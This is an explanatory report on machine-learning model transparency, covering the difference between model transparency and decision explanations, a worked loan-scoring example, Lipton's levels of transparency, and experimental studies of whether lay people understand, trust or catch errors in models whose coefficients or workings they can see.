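# Transparency of machine learning models, and whether it helps people who are not specialists

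## What it means for a model to be transparent

A machine learning model is a function that turns facts about a case into a prediction, using numbers that a computer has worked out from past cases. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Model transparency means openness about how the model was built and how it computes its output. It differs from a decision explanation, which tells the person concerned why the model gave one particular result. Either is possible without the other. A lender could publish every number in its model without helping a refused applicant understand the decision, or it could keep the model secret and still tell the applicant which fact led to the refusal.

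### How a model comes about

If a lender wants to know which applicants will repay, someone first has to turn that question into a quantity a computer can predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls this step problem formulation and gives an example from lending, where "creditworthiness" becomes the probability of missing a payment. The creditor must still decide how many months of missed payments count as default, as *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), a typical definition in credit scoring is a payment 90 days overdue within a fixed period.

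No later step repairs a bad choice of target. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that more data only makes a model better at capturing a flawed target. The records of who defaulted can also be wrong, and *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) notes that if the training and test data contain the same mistake, nobody can know when the model errs.

A model's transparency also depends partly on how developers prepare the data and choose the features before training. A feature is one input the model uses, such as income or number of missed payments. Developers of traditional credit models often start with hundreds of candidate features. They clean the records, group each candidate's values into bands, and keep only the features whose effect on predicted default makes sense to a person.

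The developer also picks a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns the training data into a fitted model. For a simple lending model, training is a search for the numbers with which the model assigns the highest probability to the repayments and defaults that actually happened. The fitted model is the function with all its numbers set. The lender still has to add a rule for turning the model's output into a decision, such as a cut-off below which it refuses the loan.

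### What a lender can disclose

A lender that wants to be transparent about its model has three separate things to disclose. The first is how it built the model: the target, the training data, the candidate features, the learning algorithm, and who chose them. The second is the fitted model itself, and the third is the reason for a particular decision. Someone with the fitted model can reproduce every decision but cannot see whose records were used to train it. From the development records alone, people can learn a good deal about how careful the lender was, but very little about why it rejected a particular applicant.

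Writers on auditing make similar distinctions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only feed in cases and observe the outputs. White-box access covers the system's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, data and internal test results. The paper concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum access may not be enough for a rigorous audit.

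The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, approaches transparency from the perspective of the people affected by a decision. It separates process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs a system through design and deployment, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision. The full guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

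### Words that authors use differently

"Transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" have no settled meanings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, some hold that explainable models are always interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and others use the words interchangeably. Specialists are divided in much the same way. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 experts from industry and universities. Seven said that "explainability" and "interpretability" are interchangeable, and ten tied interpretability to the model's internals. The sample is small and comes from one branch of the field, but the experts work with these methods.

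Official and academic definitions also differ. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency, associates transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why". *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) associates transparency with things like model structure and training data, and explainability with the reason for one prediction. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines transparency as being accessible and understandable to people without a technical background.

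Under the EU AI Act paper's definition, a model is transparent only if lay people understand it, which makes it true by definition that transparency helps them understand. In the rest of this report, "model transparency" therefore means openness about how a model was built and how the fitted model computes its output, whether or not a given reader can follow it. "Decision explanation" means the account of one result for the person concerned. "Interpretability" appears only where a cited author uses it.

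### A loan model worked through

Here is a small invented model of the kind a lender might fit:

Score = 1.0 + 0.2 × years in job − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.03 × debt as a percentage of income

The lender approves applicants who score 0 or more. An applicant with 2 years in the job, 2 missed payments and debt at 40% of income scores 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.6 − 1.2 = −1.4, so the lender refuses. With no missed payments, the same applicant would score +0.2 and the lender would approve.

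The score is in log-odds of repayment. The odds are the probability that the applicant repays divided by the probability that the applicant does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To get back to a probability:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718

A score of −1.4 means odds of about one to four, or a probability of about 0.20. A score of 0 means a probability of 0.50. Using that as the cut-off keeps the arithmetic easy, though it would be reckless for a real lender.

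A coefficient is the number by which the model multiplies a feature before adding everything up. The −0.8 means that each missed payment lowers the log-odds by 0.8, which multiplies the odds by about 0.45. How much the probability falls depends on the person's starting score. For someone with a score of +0.2, one more missed payment lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.35. Someone with ten years in the job, no debt and a clean record has a score of +3.0, and one missed payment lowers that person's probability only from 0.95 to 0.90.

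Statisticians have trouble interpreting these coefficients too. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of some 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) relay a warning that the size of a coefficient also reflects differences between people that the model leaves out. One lender's −0.8 therefore can't safely be compared with another's. They also cite a study in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies, such as "20 in 100".

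### What the auditor learns and what the applicant learns

An auditor who has the formula can work out the result for any applicant, real or hypothetical. One missed payment weighs as much as four years in the job, or about 27 percentage points of debt. Someone new to a job with no missed payments passes with debt of up to 33% of income. Race and postcode are not among the features, though the auditor would need data to find out whether years in the job stands in for age. For a model this simple, submitting test cases without seeing the formula would be nearly as useful. If the lender's system displays scores, four well-chosen cases would reveal all four numbers in the formula. Test cases would not reveal how the lender defined default, however many the auditor ran.

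The refused applicant has little use for knowing how much job tenure offsets a given amount of debt. A more useful message would be, "We refused you because you have two missed payments. With none, we would have approved you." This is a counterfactual statement, which describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such statements to everyone subject to an automated decision. In its example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same person at £45,000. In general, a counterfactual statement lists the variables that produced the score and gives the score that would have followed if they had taken other specified values and everything else had stayed the same.

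They give the person affected three possible aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to find out what to change before trying again. None of these, they argue, requires the internal logic of the model. The applicant above can check whether the two missed payments are real, which is a good start on contesting the refusal. (What the law obliges a lender to say is a separate matter.)

One counterfactual statement is only a sample of what the formula contains, however. The same applicant could have received several others:

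| Change to the application | Score | Probability of repayment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | 0.20 | Refused |
| One missed payment instead of two | −0.6 | 0.35 | Refused |
| No debt at all | −0.2 | 0.45 | Refused |
| No missed payments | +0.2 | 0.55 | Approved |
| Nine years in the job instead of two | 0.0 | 0.50 | Approved |
| One missed payment and debt at 20% | 0.0 | 0.50 | Approved |

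A lender that rejects an applicant can often give several counterfactual explanations, each describing a change that would have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues say that the ideal one changes as little as possible, but which change is smallest depends on how one compares a missed payment with seven more years in a job. They leave the choice of measure open and suggest that a varied set of explanations, chosen with regard to what the person can change, will often be more useful than the single closest one. The lender therefore has room to choose what to tell the applicant. "With nine years in your job, we would have approved you" is true but nearly useless to someone who has worked there for two. The applicant can't change a missed payment either, unless the lender's records are wrong or old entries drop out. The advice also holds only as long as the lender keeps the same model.

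A counterfactual statement can be true without giving a good reason. Wachter and colleagues mention in a footnote someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. A lender whose model used star signs could truthfully tell an applicant that a January birthday would have secured the loan. That applicant, at least, could then see that the model was absurd. Wachter and colleagues also show five statements from a test on law school data. In two of them, the person would have needed a higher test score and would have needed to be white. The other three mentioned only the test score, so those three people would have had no hint that race played a part, though an auditor with the list of features would have seen it at once.

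### Five kinds of model and what there is to inspect

The loan formula is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant (1.0 in the example). The coefficients and the constant are all there is to inspect, and they fit on one line. This simple form also makes the model inflexible. The fifth missed payment changes the result by exactly as much as the first, even if that doesn't fit the data.

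An additive model is more flexible than a linear one. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the first missed payment might lower an applicant's score by 1.2 and each later one by only 0.3. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line. A reader can look at the graph for each feature and see how much that feature contributed to an applicant's score.

A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, each about one feature. "More than one missed payment?" might lead to "Debt above 30% of income?", and so on until the path ends in a prediction. A reader can follow one applicant's path without any mathematics. However, single trees tend to fit the quirks of their training data and then do worse on new cases.

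Boosted trees remedy that weakness. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. Anyone with the model can print out every tree and read every split, but an applicant's score is a sum over all the trees, so no single path accounts for it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that combining trees loses every transparent property. Belle and Papantonis (2020) write somewhat more cautiously in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* that a handful of trees could still count as transparent, but that the collections people use in practice are too big.

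In a neural network, layers of nodes connect the features to the output. Each node multiplies the values it receives by weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. It then adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. A person inspecting the network can look at its layout and its weights. A large network may have millions of weights, and a single weight usually has no meaning that a person could put into words.

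### Lipton's three levels

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected to simply ranking models like these five from clear to opaque, and in particular to the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. He separated three senses in which someone might call a model transparent.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The loan formula passes this test, since anyone with a calculator can do it in less than a minute. Lipton noticed that the test has two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A tree with 20 levels of splits can have over a million end points, but sorting one applicant takes only 20 questions.

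A model is decomposable if a person can understand what every input, number and calculation in it means. An input called "missed payments" meets this requirement if the lender explains what it counts. An index that combines forty account statistics would not meet it, even in a linear model with only three coefficients.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution on any data set. They had no such proof for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote, although the training methods clearly worked. The difference hardly matters to an applicant, but it matters a good deal to an auditor who wants to know whether rerunning the same training on the same data could have given the lender quite different coefficients.

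Distinguishing these senses allowed Lipton to argue that no family of models is transparent by nature. A linear model with enough features, or a deep enough tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with the three loan features, two nodes in the middle and one output has 11 numbers, while a linear model with 500 features has 501. A patient person could compute the network's output by hand but would probably give up on the linear model.

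This shows that "we use a linear model" is no evidence of simulatability unless the model's size is also stated. It is weaker evidence about the neural networks people use in practice. Belle and Papantonis concede that a very simple network could be simulatable, but add that such a model has very little practical interest. The small network's 11 numbers make it simulatable, but it is not decomposable, because its two middle nodes need not correspond to anything in an applicant's life.

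The widely used survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rules out that combination because it treats the three levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. It also shifts the meaning of algorithmic transparency towards the user's understanding of how the model gets from input to output. This report uses Lipton's definition, which separates the learning algorithm from the fitted model and so fits the distinction between disclosing how a lender built a model and disclosing the model itself.

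Lipton also warned about coefficients that look easy to read. He pointed out that in a model that predicts flu, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. In an invented example, 90 of 100 old people and 10 of 100 young people are vaccinated. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. Overall, about 9% of the vaccinated catch flu and under 6% of the unvaccinated do, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model without age therefore gives vaccination a coefficient that raises the predicted risk, and adding age reverses the sign.

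The arithmetic in both models is correct. A coefficient describes how a feature is associated with the outcome, given the other features in that model. A reader who takes it as the feature's effect in the world can get the direction wrong. The same could happen to "years in job" in the loan formula if the lender added the applicant's age, and nobody could tell that from the published formula alone.

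### Explanations after the fact

Lipton contrasted transparency with post-hoc explanation, which is produced after a model gives its output and need not show how the model works. His examples were text in ordinary language, a picture of what a network responds to, similar past cases, and a simple model that imitates the complicated one near the case in question. If the lender switched to boosted trees, it could still fit a small linear model to the trees' behaviour around this applicant and report that missed payments mattered most. For an applicant with different figures, the same method might rank debt first.

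Lipton observed that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another, and that their explanations can still be useful. However, the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that someone who tunes a model's explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but false. It compares this to admissions decisions that are justified by citing leadership or originality, when those reasons disguise discrimination.

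Counterfactual statements are post-hoc explanations, since a lender can produce one from any model without revealing how the model works. Anyone with black-box access can check one by entering the changed values and looking at the result, which makes it easier to verify than a paragraph of plausible prose. This check does not show whether the lender picked the most relevant statement.

### Who asks for what

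How useful an explanation is depends on who needs it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a system by role, using a loan as an example. The developer, at the lender or an outside firm, wants to improve the model and needs to see both its internals and its behaviour on single cases. The auditor, who may be a financial regulator or an ombudsman, also needs to see both, and may have to rerun old decisions on the model as it stood at the time. The official who deals with applicants needs to know what to enter and what to tell them. The senior staff who set the lending policy want to make good decisions with the output, and Tomsett and colleagues doubt that seeing the internals would help them much unless they also operate the system.

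The person affected by a decision wants to know why it was made, and to challenge or change it. This can conflict with the interests of a lender, who may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it. In Lipton's example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. Tomsett and colleagues also include past borrowers among the people involved, because their records were used to train the model. These borrowers may not know that their records were used.

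*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), which coded 58 papers on interpretability, argues that a person's role says little about what they know, and that a scale from novice to expert ignores lived experience. For example, a refused applicant may be a statistician, and even an applicant with no training in statistics may know better than anyone at the bank why the two payments were late.

Access to a model is therefore only a first step. Zhong treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question that making information visible does not settle, and researchers have tested it in experiments with lay people. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues expect non-experts to need extra help, such as graphs, even with linear models. Understanding a model can also require knowledge of the field where it is used. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who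 also had asthma. Anyone who understands a minus sign could find that in an open model. But it takes some knowledge of hospitals to suspect that these patients' risk was lower because they had received more aggressive treatment, and to see the danger of sending them home based on the prediction.

Most people are therefore more likely to benefit from an open model through an expert, journalist, court or regulator who reads it on their behalf than by reading it themselves. A loan applicant who has never heard of log-odds can still benefit from the published formula if an ombudsman works through it and finds that the lender counted the same missed payment twice.

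## What lay people did with visible coefficients

A linear model with two features is about the easiest kind to make transparent, so if visible coefficients help people who are not specialists, they should help here. Researchers can test this by giving all participants the same model and showing its coefficients to only some of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, with 3,800 participants in all. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before running each experiment. The final version appeared in 2021, so this is earlier evidence, but newer studies still compare their results with it.

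### The apartment-price experiments

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

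Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four displays. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and the participant saw either its coefficients or only its prediction. The first two experiments also included a group with no model.

The design depends on the model giving the same predictions in all four groups. To ensure this, the researchers fitted the two-feature model first, kept its constant and both coefficients in the eight-feature model, and fitted only the other six coefficients. They rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched. Differences in behaviour between the groups therefore came from the display.

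In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had really sold for. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. This produced three measures:

- **Simulating the model:** how far the participant's guess was from the model's actual prediction. A small gap suggests that the person understands how the model works.
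- **Following the model:** how far the participant's own estimate was from the model's prediction on the ten ordinary apartments. A small gap was desirable, because the model was more accurate than the people.
- **Catching its mistakes:** the same distance on the last two apartments, which had odd layouts and for which the model's price was much too high. Here a large gap was desirable.

### How the bathroom coefficient goes wrong

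The two-feature model is short enough to memorise:

Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For the last apartment, the researchers invented a one-bedroom home with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The table shows the price calculation for this apartment, an ordinary one-bathroom version for comparison, and the other two odd apartments from the experiments.

| Apartment | Calculation | Model's price |
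|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 726 sq ft (comparison) | 350,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 | $816,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | 700,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 | $1,190,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 | $1,516,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | 1,050,000 + 350,000 − 260,000 | $1,140,000 |

The model adds $700,000 to the price for two extra bathrooms, even though the floor area stays the same. The two-bathroom apartment was real and had sold for $649,000, so the model's price for it was 83% too high.

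The $350,000 coefficient is calculated correctly, but it probably reflects much of what makes a larger home expensive, because in most homes extra bathrooms come with extra bedrooms. Like the vaccination coefficient in Lipton's flu example, it describes an association in the data, and it misleads when someone applies it to a case where the usual association doesn't hold. Neither version of the model accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

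A specialist can see this from the formula, as the researchers did. They designed the odd apartments after noticing how much the model would add for a bathroom with everything else held fixed, and they point out that a hidden model would have made this harder. Could lay people see it from the same formula?

### What the first two experiments found

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were much better at predicting the model's output than the other three groups. The difference was about 12 times its standard error, the amount such a difference typically varies by chance. A difference of more than about two standard errors is hard to attribute to chance.

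However, they did not follow the model more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. On ordinary apartments, the two groups differed by only 0.67 standard errors. They reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to those predictions. The second experiment found no clear difference in confidence.

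On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a model gave higher prices than people without one. Those who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price of $1.5 million than those who could not, and the difference was about three standard errors. The paper's analysis tables imply a gap of roughly $37,000, or 2.5% of the model's price, while individual estimates typically varied by about $200,000. The effect is small, but its direction is interesting because people usually argue for open models by saying that openness exposes errors.

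Results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. In the planned comparison, the groups did not clearly differ in how far their estimates were from the model's price. In an unplanned comparison with the real sale price, people who saw the coefficients made larger errors. People with no model did better than people with one on this apartment, but worse on ordinary apartments.

New York prices might have confused people who live elsewhere, so the second experiment divided them by ten and repeated the procedure with 750 new participants. The pattern was the same. The tables imply a gap of about $6,700 on a three-bathroom apartment that the model priced at about $150,000, which is proportionally larger than the gap in the first experiment.

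People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at simulating the model, strayed furthest from its predictions, and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but they found the same pattern in both experiments. The eight-feature formula also had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which a lay reader could easily take for a mistake. The coefficient corrects for the bedrooms and bathrooms that the model has already counted.

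### Is information overload the cause?

The third experiment changed the order of events. A thousand new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard there was a model. They then saw each apartment again, with the model's prediction next to their first estimate, and could revise that estimate.

This let the researchers calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the model's prediction, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and ends at $1.25 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, there was no clear difference between the open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Labelling the hidden model's predictions as those of a "human expert" made no clear difference either.

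People with visible coefficients did get better at catching errors, and now corrected the inflated prices about as well as everyone else. This may be because they had already had to price the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms themselves, which required them to look at its details.

In an abandoned pilot for this experiment, participants gave a first estimate of each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the open two-feature model gave first estimates that were already closer to the prediction. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier examples and were applying them themselves. If so, an open model can teach people something about prices, but they may also learn its mistakes.

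Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two causes for the poor error-catching in the first two experiments. One was information overload, with the numbers on display distracting people from the apartment. The other was anchoring, the tendency of a number already in view to pull later estimates towards it. Participants made their final estimates with their own guess of the model's output still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed high, while those with a hidden model had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

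To separate the two, the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. It used only the two-feature model, with 800 new participants and both three-bathroom apartments from the table. Half the participants saw a red message above each of these apartments, saying that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account.

Among people who didn't see the message, those with visible coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices than those without, by about 3.5 standard errors for each apartment. The message eliminated this disadvantage for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the 350-square-foot apartment, it reduced the gap to 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. The message also improved people's estimates in general.

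Anchoring on one's own guess is an unlikely explanation, since participants in the fourth experiment did not make a guess. The case for overload is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not measure attention directly and the two-feature formula has only three numbers. A message pointing out the odd layout would help anyone who had overlooked it, whatever the reason, so its success does not establish that overload was the cause. People may instead have found the simple sum convincing and looked no further. The experiments show that people who could see the formula were more likely to let an odd case pass, and that a plain warning largely fixed this. The researchers also suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, but they did not test that.

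### Experiments that measured understanding

The apartment experiments found a large gain in one outcome, people's ability to predict what a small model will do. Other researchers who studied this outcome more closely mostly found gains too.

In another earlier study, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested 199 people on Mechanical Turk with a linear model that used 15 attributes to sort applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while others saw only the attributes and the decision. Within each of these groups, half could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, and the other half could only browse fixed examples. A control group got a list of the attributes.

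Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions were about how the model would classify an applicant, and others were about which change would help an applicant most. People can answer many such questions with common sense, since anyone would guess that better grades help. The researchers therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked what raising each would do.

| Display | Average correct answers out of 12 |
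|---|---|
| List of attributes only (control) | 4.6 |
| Fixed examples, workings hidden | 5.2 |
| Fixed examples, workings visible | 6.0 |
| Adjustable inputs, workings hidden | 6.9 |
| Adjustable inputs, workings visible | 7.5 |

Seeing how the model worked raised scores by about one correct answer, and being able to change the inputs raised them by about two. People who experimented with a hidden model scored higher on average than people who studied a static chart of an open one. This fits the loan example, where four well-chosen test cases are enough to work out the whole formula. Experimenting took nearly five minutes longer, and even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

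Adjustable inputs made people feel they understood the model better, but visible workings did not, even though seeing the workings improved their quiz scores. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have made people aware of how complicated the model was. They found no sign that the benefit of either feature depended on education or technical literacy.

In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) also found better understanding in a small study with 18 unpaid volunteers. Their model is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others. In the housing version, for example, access to the highway affects property tax, and property tax affects the house price. If a user sets the property tax by hand, the arrows leading into it fade, because its causes no longer affect the price through it. Each volunteer used this diagram and a SHAP-based display of the same model. SHAP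 is a popular post-hoc method that gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction.

The task was to reach a target outcome, such as bringing a house price down from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few changes as possible. People made an average of 5.68 changes to variables that could not affect the result with SHAP and 3.00 with the diagram, a reduction of 47%. They also rated their understanding at 6.1 out of 7 with the diagram and 4.3 with SHAP. But the total number of changes and the time taken did not clearly improve. The diagram fades the arrows of irrelevant variables, so it had a built-in advantage in reducing changes to those variables, the measure on which it did best.

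*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the coefficients of a linear model with the splits of a small decision tree. Both simple models were trained afterwards to imitate the same neural network, which classified wines or mushrooms using six features. The 340 participants first predicted the network's output, which they could get right half the time by guessing.

Neither format was better overall, because the tree was easier to use while it was on the screen but harder to remember afterwards. On the mushroom data, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, against 65.6% for people who could see the coefficients. On the wine data, after the researchers took the display away, people who had learned the coefficients were right 72.3% of the time, against 63.9% for people who had learned the tree.

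The participants then had to change one feature so that the network's output would flip, as a refused applicant would want to do. On the wine data, people who saw coefficients succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and people who saw the tree in 26.8%. Some attempts failed because the simple model imitates the network imperfectly, so an edit that flips the simple model does not always flip the network. Even so, being able to predict a decision did not mean that people could find a way to change it.

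These figures also cover only people who passed a short comprehension check on the displays. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed it, nearly half of those who took it. That failure rate is probably more important than the accuracy scores for anyone planning to publish coefficients for the general public.

The curves of an additive model may be easier to read, at least with instructions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that 25 people, from novices to experts, answered five warm-up questions about such curves with 83.2% accuracy. The sample is tiny and mixed, so this shows only that the format is readable.

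Researchers have also begun to show lay people the inside of language models, the large neural networks that produce text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that translates the network's intermediate states, layer by layer, into the words they come closest to. Users can drag a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum and watch the predicted city change from Rome to Paris. In a study with 61 non-experts, the researchers compared the display with Transformer Explainer, an established interactive guide to how such networks are built.

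The knowledge test was inconclusive. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Both groups saw some of a model's internals, so the study can't show whether seeing them helps. In an earlier workshop, philosophy graduate students used one of the same techniques and found patterns that interested them, but one was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

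### Trust can move without understanding

Cheng and colleagues found that none of their displays changed participants' trust, although the displays clearly improved understanding. Some participants explained that they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however well it worked. Hoque and Mueller found no gain in trust either.

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an effect on trust that depends on the person. In a real online course, students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the results for harsh or lenient graders. The 103 students in the analysis had also graded their own work, so Kizilcec knew what they expected. Each student saw one of three messages with the final grade, then answered four questions about whether the process was understandable, fair, accurate and trustworthy. The table gives the average of those answers on a scale from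 0 to 6.

| What the student saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and a description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades and how the algorithm changed them | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When students saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the process less than the others did. With a description of the procedure, they trusted it about as much as the others, but when the underlying numbers were added, they again trusted it less. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information made little difference.

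The description that worked included technical language, "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students could have checked. It also explained that the adjustment corrected for easy and harsh graders, which is probably what reassured them. Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers may have undone the effect by confusing people or by drawing attention back to the disappointing grade. Each cell had about 17 students on average, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

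Higher trust should not be the goal of showing people how a model works, because people should trust a biased model less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain individual predictions, using biased models. Participants who understood the model better tended to see more bias in it and therefore to trust it slightly less. The correlation between understanding and trust was −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1.

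In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people online designed a chatbot for emotional support by writing its instructions. Some saw a chart, calculated from the network's internal activity, that predicted how empathetic, toxic or flattering the chatbot would be. The chart raised their trust, but they revised their designs no differently from people who didn't see it. Participants' expectations also differed from the internal scores on 11 of 15 traits. The researchers call this misjudgement, a description that assumes the scores correctly predict the chatbot's behaviour.

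### Reliance and error-catching in newer experiments

Reliance is whether people use a model, which can differ from whether they trust it. The newer evidence on reliance supports the apartment experiments.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day. Participants had an additive model to help them, and about half saw its six curves when the researchers introduced it. The researchers also varied how much control people had over the model's predictions. Some had to use them unchanged or not at all, some could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy.

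Among the 180 people who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. That difference could easily be due to chance. Being able to adjust the model mattered much more. When people could adjust it a little, 73.9% chose it, compared with 51.1% when they could not.

People who had seen the curves were off by 108.8 bicycles on average, and the others by 115.9. This difference could also have been due to chance, but the people who had seen the curves did better at every level of control. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably, so a modest benefit remains possible. The model alone was off by about 80, so most people would have done better to leave its predictions unchanged. The apartment experiments found the same for ordinary cases,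 and this result extends the finding from coefficients to curves and to people with a financial reason to be accurate.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The flaw was this basic rule, rather than an error planted for people to catch. The model was 93.7% accurate, which sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

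The 83 participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

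People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong (89.3% compared with 75.3%). In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more. No participant worked out the rule completely.

As in the apartment results, people given extra material failed to notice an error, but here the material did not show the model's internals. Perhaps the trouble with visible coefficients, then, lies less in the coefficients than in any screen full of accurate figures that are irrelevant to the mistake. One sentence could have honestly disclosed this model's rule, and most readers would surely have seen what was wrong with it, but Correll and colleagues did not test such a display. Their result therefore counts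 against giving people more information for its own sake, but leaves open how well lay people would do with the one fact that matters.

### What the participants had to lose

The experiments measured different outcomes, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Transparency often helped people predict a model's output, but it had no consistent effect on trust and little effect on how closely people followed the model's advice. In the apartment experiments, it made people slightly worse at catching the model's errors.

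The participants' incentives also matter. In the apartment experiments, they received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, so checking an odd apartment carefully took time and earned them nothing extra. Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the bicycle study paid participants for accuracy and still found little effect of transparency on reliance.

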